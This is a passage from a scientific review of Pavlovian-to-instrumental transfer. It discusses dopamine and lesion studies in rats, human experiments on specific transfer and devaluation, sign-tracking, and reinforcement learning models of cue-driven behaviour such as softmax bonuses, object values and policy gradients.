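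The light was on the lever, so the drug might have made the rats approach the light and press the lever by accident. Wyvell and Berridge therefore trained another group with a sound from a speaker on the wall. Compared with an injection of plain fluid, amphetamine more than doubled pressing for sugar during the sound. In a separate test, the drug did not increase rats' signs of liking a taste, which supports the idea that dopamine affects wanting rather than liking. But the cue and the lever both led to sugar, so the experiment cannot show whether amphetamine strengthened general transfer, specific transfer or both.

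Blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. In *Dissociation of pavlovian and instrumental incentive learning under dopamine antagonists*, Dickinson and colleagues (2000) found that either of two drugs that block dopamine receptors reduced transfer in rats. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) tested one of these drugs, flupenthixol, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*. They gave 16 rats 0.5 milligrams of the drug per kilogram of body weight before one test and saline before another. A sound that predicted sugar increased both pressing for sugar and visits to the food tray after saline, but neither after flupenthixol.

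The drug also reduced pressing when no cue was present, so the rats may have been less able to press. Wassum and colleagues argue against this explanation because the rats that pressed most before the cue did not reliably show the largest response to it. This evidence is weak because the two measures shared 18% of their variation, and 16 rats are too few to establish or rule out a link of that size.

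Better evidence comes from their second experiment, in which rats received sugar either 3 or 23 hours after their last food. Flupenthixol did not change how eagerly they licked the sugar, or how much hunger increased their licking. It also did not stop them from learning that sugar was worth more when they were hungry, which they showed by working harder for it later, without the drug. So dopamine seems to matter more for the effect of cues than for enjoying a reward or learning its worth.

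Ge and Balleine review work by Lex and Hauber in which blocking D1 dopamine receptors only in the core of the nucleus accumbens was enough to abolish general transfer. Ge and Balleine also report that amisulpride, which blocks D2 and D3 receptors, reduced general transfer in people.

### Working for chocolate

Many human experiments use points or pictures as rewards, which people may not want very much. *Facilitation of Voluntary Goal-Directed Action by Reward Cues* used real chocolate, with a single action that people could repeat as often as they liked. A cue previously followed by chocolate markedly increased the action over a 30-second period, while a cue not followed by chocolate did not. Cues that lasted ten seconds in training worked as well as those that lasted 30, so the effect did not require chocolate to follow within a few seconds of the cue's appearance.

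This is good evidence that cues can make people work harder for something they actually get to eat. But both the cue and the action led to chocolate, so the experiment could not separate general from specific transfer. *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* reports the first human experiment to produce general transfer without specific transfer. People responded more during cues for one reward even though their action had earned a different one.

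The effect does not always appear. In *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer effects in individuals with binge eating*, cues for food in general did not make people respond more vigorously, and responding fell when cues were present. People who regularly binged did not differ significantly from the comparison group. The cues did bias people's choices between foods, but by reducing responses for the other food rather than increasing responses for the food the cue predicted.

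### When a better cue means less pressing

In *Flexible control of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer based on expected reward value*, Marshall, Halbout and colleagues (2023) found that a cue for a small reward increased pressing more than a cue for a large one. We would expect the opposite if a cue's motivating power came from the reward it predicts.

Researchers trained 26 hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then gave them 25 sessions with two sounds, a tone and a clicker. Each sound lasted 30 seconds and ended with a fixed number of free pellets. One group got one pellet after one sound and three after the other, a second group got three and nine, and a third got three after both. The researchers then played the sounds while the lever was available but pressing it earned nothing.

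The cue for one pellet increased pressing. The cues for three and nine pellets reduced it, especially towards the end of the sound, when the food was due. The nine-pellet cue reduced pressing more than the three-pellet cue did. The rats went to the food tray instead. They did not reliably visit it more often for nine pellets than for three, although the researchers had the impression that rats expecting a large reward made fewer but longer visits.

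Marshall and colleagues describe pressing as a search for new food and going to the tray as collecting food that is already on its way. An animal that keeps searching may lose the food about to arrive, and a larger reward is a larger loss. In their view, the cue still creates an urge to press, but the rat holds it back.

A simpler explanation is that a rat cannot press the lever with its head in the tray. The researchers tested this by checking whether individual rats pressed less in the ten-second periods when they visited the tray more. Only two of 44 comparisons showed a significant link, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tray visits interrupted pressing for only about a second, and rats often pressed and then checked the tray in one sequence. However, each comparison used only 12 periods, so the method could have missed moderate competition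 between pressing and tray visits.

Their second experiment tested whether the rats pressed less during the cues out of habit. Sixteen rats learned that one sound predicted three banana pellets and another predicted three chocolate pellets, while pressing a lever earned grain pellets. The researchers then made the rats ill after they ate one of the two flavours. In the test, the rats adjusted to that flavour's lower value. Its cue reduced pressing less than the other cue did and attracted fewer visits to the tray.

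However, the cue for the devalued food did not increase pressing either. If the cue still produced a hidden urge to press, removing the reason to wait should have revealed it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the aversion may have been incomplete, or that the cue may never have gained much power to energize pressing for a different food. The experiment shows that the suppression is flexible, but not that it was masking an urge to press.

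Timing and certainty also affect the result. Cues usually increase pressing most when they are long and food arrives at unpredictable moments, as in Lingawi's experiment. In earlier work that Marshall's team reviews, cues for an unlikely reward increased pressing, while cues for a likely one reduced it. Wyvell and Berridge's wall-speaker sound was an exception. It also lasted 30 seconds and ended with three pellets, yet it increased pressing even after 140 pairings. Their rats received roughly twice as much daily food as Marshall's, so they may have been less eager to wait at the tray, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

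These findings undermine the assumption that pressing alone measures how motivating a cue is. A cue for nine pellets is not necessarily less motivating than a cue for one, because the rats' motivation may have gone into collecting the food. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments in which cues for an imminent, valuable reward did increase an instrumental action when the animals did not need to stop and collect the reward, or had first been taught that visiting the tray was pointless. A better cue may therefore produce more seeking overall but less of a particular action, depending on how soon the reward is due and whether the action interferes with collecting it. Models of response vigour that link effort directly to expected reward would need to represent that conflict.

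Some animals also seem less able to hold back from pressing the lever when food is likely or due. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, a cue for a likely reward made adolescent male rats press more, while adult males pressed less and went to the tray. A cue for an unlikely reward increased pressing by a similar amount in both age groups, so the adolescents did not simply respond more to every cue. Rats repeatedly given cocaine were also worse at switching from the lever to the tray as the food became due.

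## Specific transfer: cues that favour the action earning the same reward

A reward cue can change which action an animal chooses, as well as how hard it works. The effect on choice is called specific transfer. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. A tone that came before free pellets will make the rat press the pellet lever more, while a noise that came before free sugar solution will make it press the sugar lever more.

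### Two cues, two actions and two rewards

In the first experiment of Corbit and Balleine's study of the amygdala, rats learned to press two levers in separate sessions, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. By the end of this training, about one press in ten earned a reward. Later, over eight sessions, the rats heard a tone and a white noise for two minutes at a time. Pellets arrived at random moments during one sound and sugar solution during the other, whatever the rats did. In the final tests, the researchers gave the rats one lever at a time, played each sound and withheld all food. Rats without brain damage pressed more during the sound that predicted that lever's reward than during the other sound.

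A general increase in drive cannot explain this, because the more effective sound depended on the lever. If the sounds had only increased drive, both should have increased pressing on either lever. One sound might have been more arousing, for instance because the rat preferred sugar to pellets, but it should then have worked better on both levers. The sounds had never played during lever training, so only the food connected a sound to a lever, and the rats must have learned which food went with each sound and each lever.

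### Damage that removes one kind of transfer

Before this study, laboratories disagreed about which part of the amygdala matters for transfer. Two teams had found that damage to the central nucleus abolished transfer but damage to the basolateral part did not. A third had found that basolateral damage disrupted it. Corbit and Balleine noticed that the first two teams had used one cue and one lever, while the third had used two of each. The teams might therefore have been studying different kinds of transfer.

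To test this, they measured general transfer separately by adding a third sound, which predicted a food that neither lever earned. They compared 12 undamaged rats with ten that had damage to the basolateral amygdala and ten with damage to the central nucleus. In 2011, the same researchers ran a similar experiment on the nucleus accumbens, using a drug to silence either its core or its outer part, the shell. The table combines the amygdala results with the accumbens results described in *Food cue reactivity*, a review of how food cues affect the brain and behaviour.

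| Brain region damaged or silenced | Specific transfer | General transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | Present |
| Basolateral amygdala | Absent | Present |
| Central nucleus of the amygdala | Present | Absent |
| Shell of the nucleus accumbens | Absent | Present |
| Core of the nucleus accumbens | Present | Absent |

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation because each kind of transfer can disappear while the other remains. Neither is therefore a weaker form of the other. If damage had only ever removed specific transfer, specific transfer might just have been the more fragile of the two. The pattern also counts against an older idea that knowing which food to expect only directs general arousal towards one action. Rats with damage to the central nucleus showed no general arousal from the third sound, yet their pressing still depended on which food a sound predicted.

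The rats with amygdala damage still learned about the sounds. All three groups went to the food tray more when a sound was playing, and to a similar extent. The roles of the two amygdala regions may be less distinct than the table suggests, because specific transfer was somewhat smaller in rats with damage to the central nucleus than in undamaged rats, and groups of ten are too small to rule out a contribution from this region.

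Basolateral damage also affected how rats responded to devaluation. After an hour of eating one of the two foods, undamaged rats mostly avoided the lever for that food. Rats with basolateral damage pressed both levers about equally, although they ate less of that food when the researchers offered it again. They could tell the foods apart and had lost interest in one, but did not use this to choose a lever.

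Choosing an action because a cue brings its reward to mind (specific transfer) seems to be partly separate from choosing it because the reward is worth having (goal-directed choice), even though the same damage can disrupt both. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens abolishes specific transfer but not sensitivity to devaluation, and damage to the core does the reverse.

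### Favouring a food the rat no longer wants

In several experiments, a sound that predicted pellets still made rats press the pellet lever after they had developed an aversion to pellets. Rescorla (1994), in *Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, trained rats with a signal that marked when one action would earn food. He then presented the signal while the rats could perform a different action that had earned the same food. The signal increased this second action, and did so just as much after he had used illness to devalue the food. His signal had accompanied a rewarded action during training, so it was not purely Pavlovian, but Holland (2004) found the same result with Pavlovian cues.

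The devaluation worked in other respects. Eder and Dignath (2016), in *Cue elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, note that animals and people in such experiments consumed less of the devalued reward and worked less for it when no cue was present. The cue's effect, however, did not change. For example, an aversion to the food might reduce a rat's pressing without the cue from ten times a minute to four, while the cue adds five presses a minute both before and after the devaluation.

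Filling rats up on the food gives less consistent results. Lingawi and colleagues, whose rats lost general transfer when full, tested specific transfer in two further experiments of 16 rats each. In one, the rats spent an hour eating both foods in turn before the test, and the cues still favoured the matching levers, but less strongly. In the other, the rats filled up on only one food, and its cue still seemed to favour its own lever, but less strongly than the other cue favoured its lever.

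*Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (Panayi and Killcross, 2022) questions that last result. A rat that is full of pellets presses the pellet lever less than the sugar lever even before a cue comes on, which makes the cue's effect hard to measure. Suppose the rat presses the pellet lever twice a minute and the sugar lever eight times, and any sound makes it pause, so both rates fall to one. Subtracting the earlier rates gives −1 for the pellet lever and −7 for the sugar lever. The pellet cue then appears to favour the pellet lever by six presses a minute, although it has not increased pressing on either lever. In Lingawi's experiment, the cue for the devalued food did not raise pressing on the matching lever above its earlier rate, and most of the apparent effect came from a drop in pressing on the other lever.

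Panayi and Killcross avoided this problem by letting their rats press without reward for ten minutes before the first cue, until the rates on the two levers were about equal. The rats had just spent an hour drinking one of two flavoured solutions. With both levers available, the cue for the other solution favoured its own lever, but the cue for the solution they had been drinking also favoured that lever. In a second experiment, 14 rats had only one lever at a time, so the levers could not compete. A matching cue was then more effective than a non-matching one only if the rats had not just drunk their fill of that lever's solution.

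Panayi and Killcross suggest that after an hour of tasting lemon, the brain is temporarily less able to recall the taste, so the cue cannot remind the rat of it. If so, this result may not show that specific transfer depends on what a reward is worth, although it appears to. Illness does not dull a taste in this way, which would explain why transfer survives it. They did not test the idea directly, but if they are right, giving the rats an unfamiliar taste just after the drink should restore the memory of lemon, and therefore specific transfer, without making the rats want more lemon. Transfer may also survive illness because illness is a weaker treatment than fullness, as Lingawi and colleagues suggested for general transfer.

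### Identity, expectation or habit

Many psychologists explain specific transfer as a chain of two associations. The cue reminds the rat of the reward's identity (its taste, smell and texture), and that reminds the rat of the action. Lever training could create the second link in two ways. Each pellet follows a press, so thinking of a pellet may bring the press to mind. Each pellet also comes shortly before the next press, so pellets may become a signal to press. Neither link includes how much the rat wants the pellet, so the cue could still work after the pellet has lost its appeal.

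In a model by Bernard Balleine and Sean Ostlund, which Lingawi and colleagues favour, the reward's identity selects the action, but its current value also affects how strongly the animal performs it. This explains why specific transfer shrinks in full rats without disappearing. The model is less able to explain the illness experiments, where the effect did not shrink at all.

A second explanation is that the cue changes how likely the animal thinks it is to get a particular reward. Mahlberg, Seabrooke and colleagues argue in *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (2021) that people respond to a cue because they take it as a sign that a particular reward is available, and that they also consider whether they want it. Some experiments encourage this reasoning. In *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer (PIT)* (2025), González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues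 told volunteers that the colour of a virtual vending machine showed which snack was inside. If the colour for crisps appears, it makes sense to press the key that has previously produced crisps.

On this account, a cue affects behaviour by changing the expected value of an action:

expected value of pressing = believed chance that a press pays × worth of the reward

Suppose the cue raises the animal's believed chance that a press will earn the reward from 10% to 20%. If the reward is worth 10, the expected value of pressing rises from 1 to 2. If it is worth only 4, the expected value rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so partial devaluation shrinks the cue's effect. If it is worth nothing, the cue should have no effect. If it has become unpleasant and is worth −5, the expected value falls from −0.5 to −1, so the cue should make the animal press less.

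Rats with an aversion do not behave this way, since the cue still makes them press more. Delamater (1996), in *Effects of several extinction treatments upon the integrity of Pavlovian stimulus-outcome associations*, found another result that is hard to explain on this account. In rats, repeatedly presenting a cue without food had little effect on how well the cue produced specific transfer, and following the cue with a different reward had no detectable effect. If the cue worked by suggesting that its original food was available, both treatments should have weakened it. However, the treatments only taught the rats that the cue no longer brought free food, so a rat could in principle still treat it as a sign that pressing would earn food.

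The third explanation is that specific transfer is a habit. The trigger would have to be the thought of the reward, because the cue was never present when the animal learned the action and so cannot have come to trigger it directly. This makes the explanation hard to distinguish from a chain of associations, but one difference is that a habit should grow stronger with practice.

Garofalo and Robbins (2017), in *Triggering Avoidance*, tested this with punishments instead of rewards. In a space-war game, 38 people avoided two loud, unpleasant noises by squeezing a joystick's handle while moving it left for one noise and right for the other. A background picture that signalled one of these noises made people favour the movement that avoided it, which is specific transfer. A picture that signalled a third noise made them squeeze harder without changing which way they moved, which is general transfer.

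Specific transfer was stronger after about 400 more practice movements. It also persisted after people took off their headphones and could no longer hear any noise. Both results fit the habit explanation, but neither is strong evidence for it. The extra practice always came after the first tests, so by then people also had more experience of the pictures and the game. And once the headphones were off, neither joystick direction was better than the other, so people had no particular reason to change.

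### When people know the reward is worthless

Human studies have had mixed results on whether specific transfer survives devaluation. Lingawi and colleagues list eight papers in which it did and five in which it did not, with two papers appearing in both lists. In one imaging study, people learned that symbols and key presses led to either popcorn or Smarties, and then ate their fill of one snack. The symbols still made them work for that snack.

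More drastic devaluation can abolish specific transfer. Eder and Dignath spoiled a lemonade with a bad-tasting additive. Its cue stopped favouring the response that earned it when people knew they would have to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they would drink it later. This suggests that some earlier studies found transfer after devaluation because the reward still had some appeal, or because people did not expect to consume it soon.

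Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, removed a reward's value completely. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan and predictions before collecting the data. Inside a brain scanner, 41 people played a stockbroker who could earn three invented currencies by pressing three buttons. Nine presses on a button earned one unit of its currency. Separately, they learned which company logo went with each currency, and that a fourth logo went with none. In the test, each logo appeared for eight seconds while people pressed whichever buttons they liked, without seeing what they earned.

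At first, a logo made people favour the button for the same currency. The researchers then announced a financial crisis that made one currency worthless. While the fourth logo was on the screen, the average number of presses on that currency's button fell from about ten to about one. The worthless currency's logo no longer reliably increased pressing, but the logos for the other two currencies worked as well as before.

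This is good evidence that a reward's current worth can control specific transfer in people. It does not show that the logos worked by changing people's beliefs about their chances, because people favoured the matching button even though the instructions said that the companies' trades would not affect their own profits. The results fit better with a combination of associations and value, in which the logo brings a currency to mind and people act on that only if the currency is worth having. The devaluation was also unusually strong, because the other two currencies rose in value at the same time, from 50 to 20 units per euro, which gave people an extra reason to abandon the worthless one.

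The brain scans also tested whether the worthless currency's logo still creates an urge to press that people deliberately resist. Eder and colleagues predicted that it would increase activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in deciding when to exert self-control. Instead, activity was lower than with the fourth logo, both there and in two other regions, one that tracks value and one involved in habits.

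The simplest interpretation is that people had little urge left to resist. But much of the relative fall came from a rise in activity during the fourth logo, whose meaning had not changed, and the researchers have no firm explanation for that. Resisting the urge to press a button may also take too little effort to show up in a scan.

Experiments with instructions give better evidence that beliefs play a role. Eder and colleagues cite studies in which telling people what a cue meant reversed specific transfer without any new training, but only when people had mental capacity to spare. That fits Mahlberg's view that people reason about cues, since reasoning takes effort, but an automatic effect could still occur when people are busy or distracted.

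Expectation therefore explains a good deal of specific transfer in people but much less of it in rats. The two species might use different processes, but this is hard to judge because the experiments differ so much. Rats learn from hundreds of real meals and illnesses, while people often learn from a few dozen pictures and a sentence of instructions. The methods are hard to match because rats can't follow verbal instructions and few experimenters would make people ill.

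### Are sign-tracking and transfer one trait?

Researchers use both sign-tracking and transfer to measure incentive salience. If the same property drives both, the individuals most attracted to a cue should also show the largest changes in their other actions when it appears.

Sign-tracking, like general transfer, depends on dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, whereas specific transfer depends on the shell and the basolateral amygdala. Sign-tracking therefore seems more likely to accompany general transfer than specific transfer. However, Corbit and Balleine cite experiments in which basolateral damage weakened conditioned reinforcement, which is usually strongest in sign-trackers, so the brain regions involved do not fully separate sign-tracking from specific transfer.

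Studies suggest that sign-tracking and specific transfer may even have opposite links to impulsivity. *When cues take the wheel* (Bode, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2026), a review of cues in addiction and overeating, describes a version of the lever test for children in which sign-trackers were more impulsive and had poorer self-control. González and colleagues built on an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which adults with stronger specific transfer were less impulsive when upset and adjusted better when a reward lost its value. A strong response to a specific cue may therefore partly reflect a good memory for which reward is which.

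González's team gave 58 people two online tasks a day apart. One was the vending machine task, and the other was similar to the task in which people lose money by looking at a coloured circle. The second task measured how much a colour that signalled a large reward distracted people and slowed them down. The researchers treat this distraction as a form of sign-tracking, though it is very different from crossing a cage to gnaw a lever. Across this and a second experiment, they found that impulsivity when upset predicted the distraction, people's adjustment to devaluation and how specific transfer changed when the cue no longer led to the reward. That suggests some connection, but two behaviours can both be related to impulsivity without being a single trait.

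Even sign-tracking may not be a single trait, since Bode and colleagues report that some animals sign-track to one cue and goal-track to another. They conclude that attraction to cues, capture of attention and transfer are partly overlapping processes that vary from person to person. A stronger test would score rats for sign-tracking with the lever and tray, then measure both kinds of transfer in the same rats using three cues. If incentive salience drives all these effects, the sign-tracking scores should predict how much the third cue makes the rats press. The scores need not predict how well the other two cues direct the rats to the matching levers, because that also depends on remembering which food goes with each cue and lever.

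## Which learning algorithms reproduce these effects

An ordinary reinforcement learner, with nothing added, reproduces conditioned reinforcement, in which an animal works just to make a reward cue appear. Suppose a lever has come before food so often that its value is close to 1, and the learner then finds that poking a hole makes the lever slide out. The poke brings no food, but it moves the learner from a state worth 0 to one worth about 1. The prediction error (reward plus new value minus old value) is about 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the learner pokes the hole more often. If food never follows, the lever loses its value and the poking fades.

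Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, point out that some algorithms rely on this mechanism to learn actions whose reward is far off. In the actor-critic, for example, a component called the critic learns values, and another called the actor uses the critic's prediction errors to learn which actions to take.

Sign-tracking and general transfer are harder to reproduce because a rat gets the same food whether it gnaws the lever or ignores it, and a cue for free food does not increase the reward for pressing.

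### Pecking when pecking cancels the food

Dayan and colleagues started with a learner on an omission schedule that could either peck a lit key, which earned 0, or hold back, which earned 1. The learner kept an estimate of what each action was worth. After each trial, it moved the estimate for the action it had chosen a fraction of the way towards the reward it had received. It then chose its next action by a softmax rule, which favours the action with the higher score but sometimes picks the other:

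P(peck) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × (score for pecking − score for holding back)))

The steepness, μ, sets how strongly the difference in scores affects the choice. If μ is 0, the learner chooses at random, and if μ is very large, it almost always takes the action with the higher score.

With enough practice, the score for pecking settles at 0 and the score for holding back at 1. If μ is 5, the learner then pecks on 1 / (1 + e⁵) of trials, or 0.7%. These pecks come from the randomness in the softmax rule. Many pigeons in the early omission experiments pecked far more often.

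To keep the learner pecking, Dayan and colleagues added a Pavlovian term. The learner also tracks v, the average reward per trial when the key is lit, regardless of what it did. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much this prediction pushes the learner towards pecking:

score for holding back = (1 − ω) × (value of holding back − v)

score for pecking = (1 − ω) × (value of pecking − v) + ωv

With μ at 5, the simulated learner held back on nearly every trial when ω was 0.2, but on only about 40% of trials when ω was 0.8.

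A simplified version makes it easier to see why pecking settles where it does. Let pecking be worth 0 and holding back be worth 1, and add a bonus of π times the cue's value, V, to the score for pecking. Food comes only when the learner holds back, so V = 1 − P(peck). With μ at 5:

P(peck) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (πV − 1)))

| π | Trials with a peck | Cue's value, V | Bonus for pecking, πV |
|---|---|---|---|
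| 0 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 71% | 0.29 | 1.18 |

When π = 2 and the learner pecks on 20% of trials, the cue is worth 0.8 and the bonus is 1.6. That is more than the 1 it earns by holding back, so it pecks more. If it pecks on 80% of trials, the cue is worth 0.2 and the bonus is 0.4, so it pecks less. The two scores are equal when it pecks on half the trials. The full model also produces 50% pecking, whatever the steepness, when ω is two thirds, which gives the Pavlovian term twice the weight of the instrumental one. No bonus can make the learner peck on every trial, because pecking removes the food that gives the cue its value.

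Matching the pecking rates of Schwartz's four pigeons, which pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, would require a π between about 1.8 and 3.3. A fixed bonus cannot explain why other pigeons nearly stopped after long omission training. Dayan and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that ω could fall as an animal learns that its Pavlovian responses are not working.

The model's main weakness is that nothing in the algorithm makes pecking the Pavlovian action. The researchers chose pecking because pigeons peck at signals of food, and they suggest that evolution built in this tendency because it usually helps. If they had attached the same bonus to not pecking, the learner would have given up pecking sooner.

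### A light that diverts a traveller

Dayan and colleagues also applied the Pavlovian term to a maze of 8 by 12 squares. Food worth 1 lay just inside an n-shaped fence, and the simulated animal could move one square at a time in four directions. Its instrumental scores guided it to the food by a short route. They then switched on a light elsewhere in the maze, which the animal had learned to associate with food, and added a tendency to approach the light, weighted by ω.

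When ω was small, the animal still went to the food. At intermediate weights, the light captured the animal only if it started from certain squares. The researchers use the term "event horizon" for the area from which the animal is likely to reach the light first. At large weights, this area covered almost the whole maze.

The simulation shows that a modest attraction to a cue can redirect a long sequence of actions, not just a single peck. But the researchers gave the light the same strength as the food and assumed that the animal already knew the best route to each, and real attraction may be cruder. They cite Wolfgang Köhler's observation that when food was behind a fence, dogs released far from it ran around the fence, while dogs released close to it ran straight toward the food and got stuck.

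They also suggest why the Brelands' animals got worse with practice. An animal that plans ahead can foresee that clutching a coin will delay its food, so it has a reason to resist. Once the action becomes a habit, the animal only compares stored values, and the Pavlovian bonus competes with them directly. If so, brain damage that prevents habits from forming should also reduce this misbehaviour, but the researchers did not test this prediction.

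### Fitting the bonus to people

Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024), in *Pavlovian impatience*, fitted a similar bonus to the choices of 184 people. In an online game, they learned to press a key for some pictures of gems and hold back for others. A correct choice won either €28 in 120 days or a smaller amount that day. The researchers had adjusted the smaller amount until each person found the two about equally attractive. People pressed on about 60% of trials when the money was immediate and 52% when it was delayed, although pressing was correct equally often for both.

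Adding πV to the score for pressing, with V set to 1 for immediate money and −1 for delayed money, could reproduce this. A model without this term did about as well by assuming that people learn more quickly from pressing when immediate money follows, and from holding back when delayed money follows. No model fitted most people best, and some people showed the opposite bias, so the difference in behaviour is better established than the equation. Immediate money also did not make people press faster, so the bias affected whether they acted but not how vigorously.

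### Values that belong to objects

The model by Lesaint and colleagues combines planning with stored values for objects, and it produces approach without adding a bonus to one particular action. An ordinary model-free learner stores separate values for going to the food tray while the lever is out and going there between trials. In Lesaint's model, each action uses the value of the object it is directed at, so going to the tray uses the same value in both situations. Going to the lever and biting it both use the lever's value.

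Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, set out the equations. After each action, the learner corrects the value of the object it acted on:

δ = r + γ × (value of the best object to act on next) − V(object)

V(object) becomes V(object) + αδ

Between trials, the tray loses a fraction of its value to represent visits that find it empty, while the lever keeps its value. Planning separately gives each action an advantage, which is its planned value minus that of the best action available. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and the others have negative ones. A weight, w, combines the two systems:

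score = (1 − w) × advantage from planning + w × V(object)

Suppose going to the lever has an advantage of −0.2 because the rat must still walk to the tray afterwards. The lever is worth 0.8. The tray is worth 0.5 if long gaps between trials give the rat time for many empty visits, and 0.9 if the gaps are short. These values are invented, but the softmax steepness of 6.7 is the one Cinotti and colleagues used.

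| Weight on object values, w | Chooses the lever after long gaps | Chooses the lever after short gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (planning only) | 21% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 27% |
| 1 (object values only) | 88% | 34% |

When the gaps are long, changing only w turns a goal-tracker into a sign-tracker. Shortening the gaps makes even a learner with w = 1 prefer the tray, so a rat that goal-tracks under one schedule might sign-track under another.

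Cinotti and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated 500 trials with each system alone. Shorter gaps clearly increased goal-tracking when object values controlled behaviour, but made little or no difference when planning did. Both simulations used the same learning settings, which removes one doubt about the original model, where each type of rat had its own settings.

Lee's team had already tested the original model's prediction and found that rats goal-track more when the gaps are shorter. That supports the idea of object values, but it does not show that a planning system works alongside them, because object values alone produced the effect in the simulations.

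*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* describes how the same approach can also produce persistent pecking on an omission schedule. But the researchers still decide in advance which object each action is aimed at, and the model would need something like the κ term to explain the salt-lever result.

### Why a general boost can change nothing

The obvious way to model general transfer is to add the cue's value to the score of every action, but under a softmax rule this has no effect. For any number of actions, the rule is:

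P(action) = e^(μ × score) / sum of e^(μ × score) over all actions

Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator of this fraction and every term in the sum by e^(μc), so that factor cancels and every probability stays the same.

A model can avoid this by including rest as an option and giving the bonus only to the other actions. Suppose a rat can press a left lever, press a right lever or rest, and does each a third of the time. A cue then doubles the softmax weight of each lever but not of resting. The weights are now 2, 2 and 1, so the rat presses each lever 40% of the time and rests 20% of the time. The cue makes the rat more active without making it favour either lever, as in pure general transfer.

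Specific transfer would require a bonus for only one lever. The cue's value doesn't identify that lever, since a value of 0.8 could stand for pellets or sugar. The learner must also store which food goes with the cue and which goes with each lever. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) uses a reinforcement learning model to separate the effects of value from those of specific actions and of general activation or inhibition.

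### Choosing how fast to act

A rest option changes how often an animal acts, but an animal also chooses how quickly to carry out each action. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled this as a trade-off. Acting quickly takes more effort, so an action that takes time t has an effort cost of C/t. Acting slowly delays every later reward. If the animal earns an average of R per second, after subtracting its costs, then spending t seconds on one action costs it Rt in lost opportunities. The part of the cost that depends on speed is:

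cost = C/t + Rt

The cost is lowest where a small change in t makes no difference, which means that −C/t² + R = 0. The best delay is therefore:

t = √(C/R)

If C is 4, the best delay is two seconds when the average reward, R, is 1 and one second when R is 4, so R must quadruple to halve the delay. The exact formula applies when food depends on the number of presses. When food depends partly on elapsed time, the calculation is more complicated, but a higher average reward still favours faster responding.

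The formula does not include the type of reward an action earns. When a rat gets hungrier, each pellet is worth more to it, so R rises and every action should speed up, including grooming. This would explain why hungrier rats also work harder for water, which otherwise looks like wasted effort.

Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine, as distinct from its brief bursts, signals R. They simulated a loss of dopamine by cutting the value of R used to choose actions by 60%, which makes the best delay about 1.6 times as long. The simulated rats pressed less, especially when each pellet required many presses, as do real rats with damaged dopamine systems. In the model, all presses slow down by the same proportion, but the effect is hard to see when every press earns a pellet because the rats spend most of the session eating.

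Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, applied the idea to general transfer. A rat does not lose free food by pressing slowly, because the food arrives whatever the rat does. An ideal learner would therefore leave free food out of R, and a cue for free food would not change how fast it pressed. Niv explains transfer by proposing that animals mistakenly include free food in R. For example, if R is 1 and a cue makes the rat behave as if R were 2, the best delay falls from 2 seconds to 1.4, and the rat presses about 40% faster.

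There is independent evidence that animals make this kind of mistake. When food comes equally often with and without a press, they press less but do not stop, so they seem to overestimate how much of the food they are earning. The explanation also fits the finding that dopamine-blocking drugs reduce transfer.

However, the model cannot represent a cue that appears and disappears, so Niv could only extend it informally. It also suggests that a cue for more food should make animals press faster, but Marshall's rats pressed less during a cue for nine pellets than during a cue for one. A version that explained both would have to include what animals lose by being away from the tray when the food arrives.

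Some evidence also counts against the idea that dopamine signals R. In *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), healthy people performed two tasks that involved decisions about effort. As the title indicates, changing dopamine affected how vigorously people responded, but not by changing the cost of lost time. The square-root rule could still be right if something else in the brain signals R.

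### When the reward does not depend on the action

Policy-gradient training, a common way to train artificial agents, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of first learning a value for each. The agent tries an action, and training makes that action more likely if the reward was better than a baseline and less likely if it was worse. For each adjustable number θ in the agent's network:

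change in θ ∝ (r − b) × ∂ log P(action)/∂θ

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", r is the reward and b is the baseline, which does not depend on the action. The last term is how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of the action's probability.

Suppose an agent sees a lever and then receives a reward that averages c, whatever it does. To find the average change, multiply the change for each action by the probability of that action and add them up. Since P × ∂ log P equals ∂P, this gives:

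average change ∝ (c − b) × sum of ∂P(action)/∂θ = (c − b) × ∂(1)/∂θ = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the derivative of their sum is 0. On average, training does not push the agent towards the lever or away from it.

A numerical example shows the same cancellation. Let θ be the agent's preference for approaching the lever, and suppose the agent currently approaches 30% of the time. The reward is 1 whether or not it approaches, and the baseline is 0. Each approach raises θ by 0.7 times the step size, and each failure to approach lowers it by 0.3 times the step size. The average change in θ is therefore proportional to 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

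Individual updates are not zero, though, so a run of approaches could strengthen the habit by chance, much as Skinner thought accidental rewards produced his pigeons' routines. A baseline of 1 would prevent this, because r − b would always be 0.

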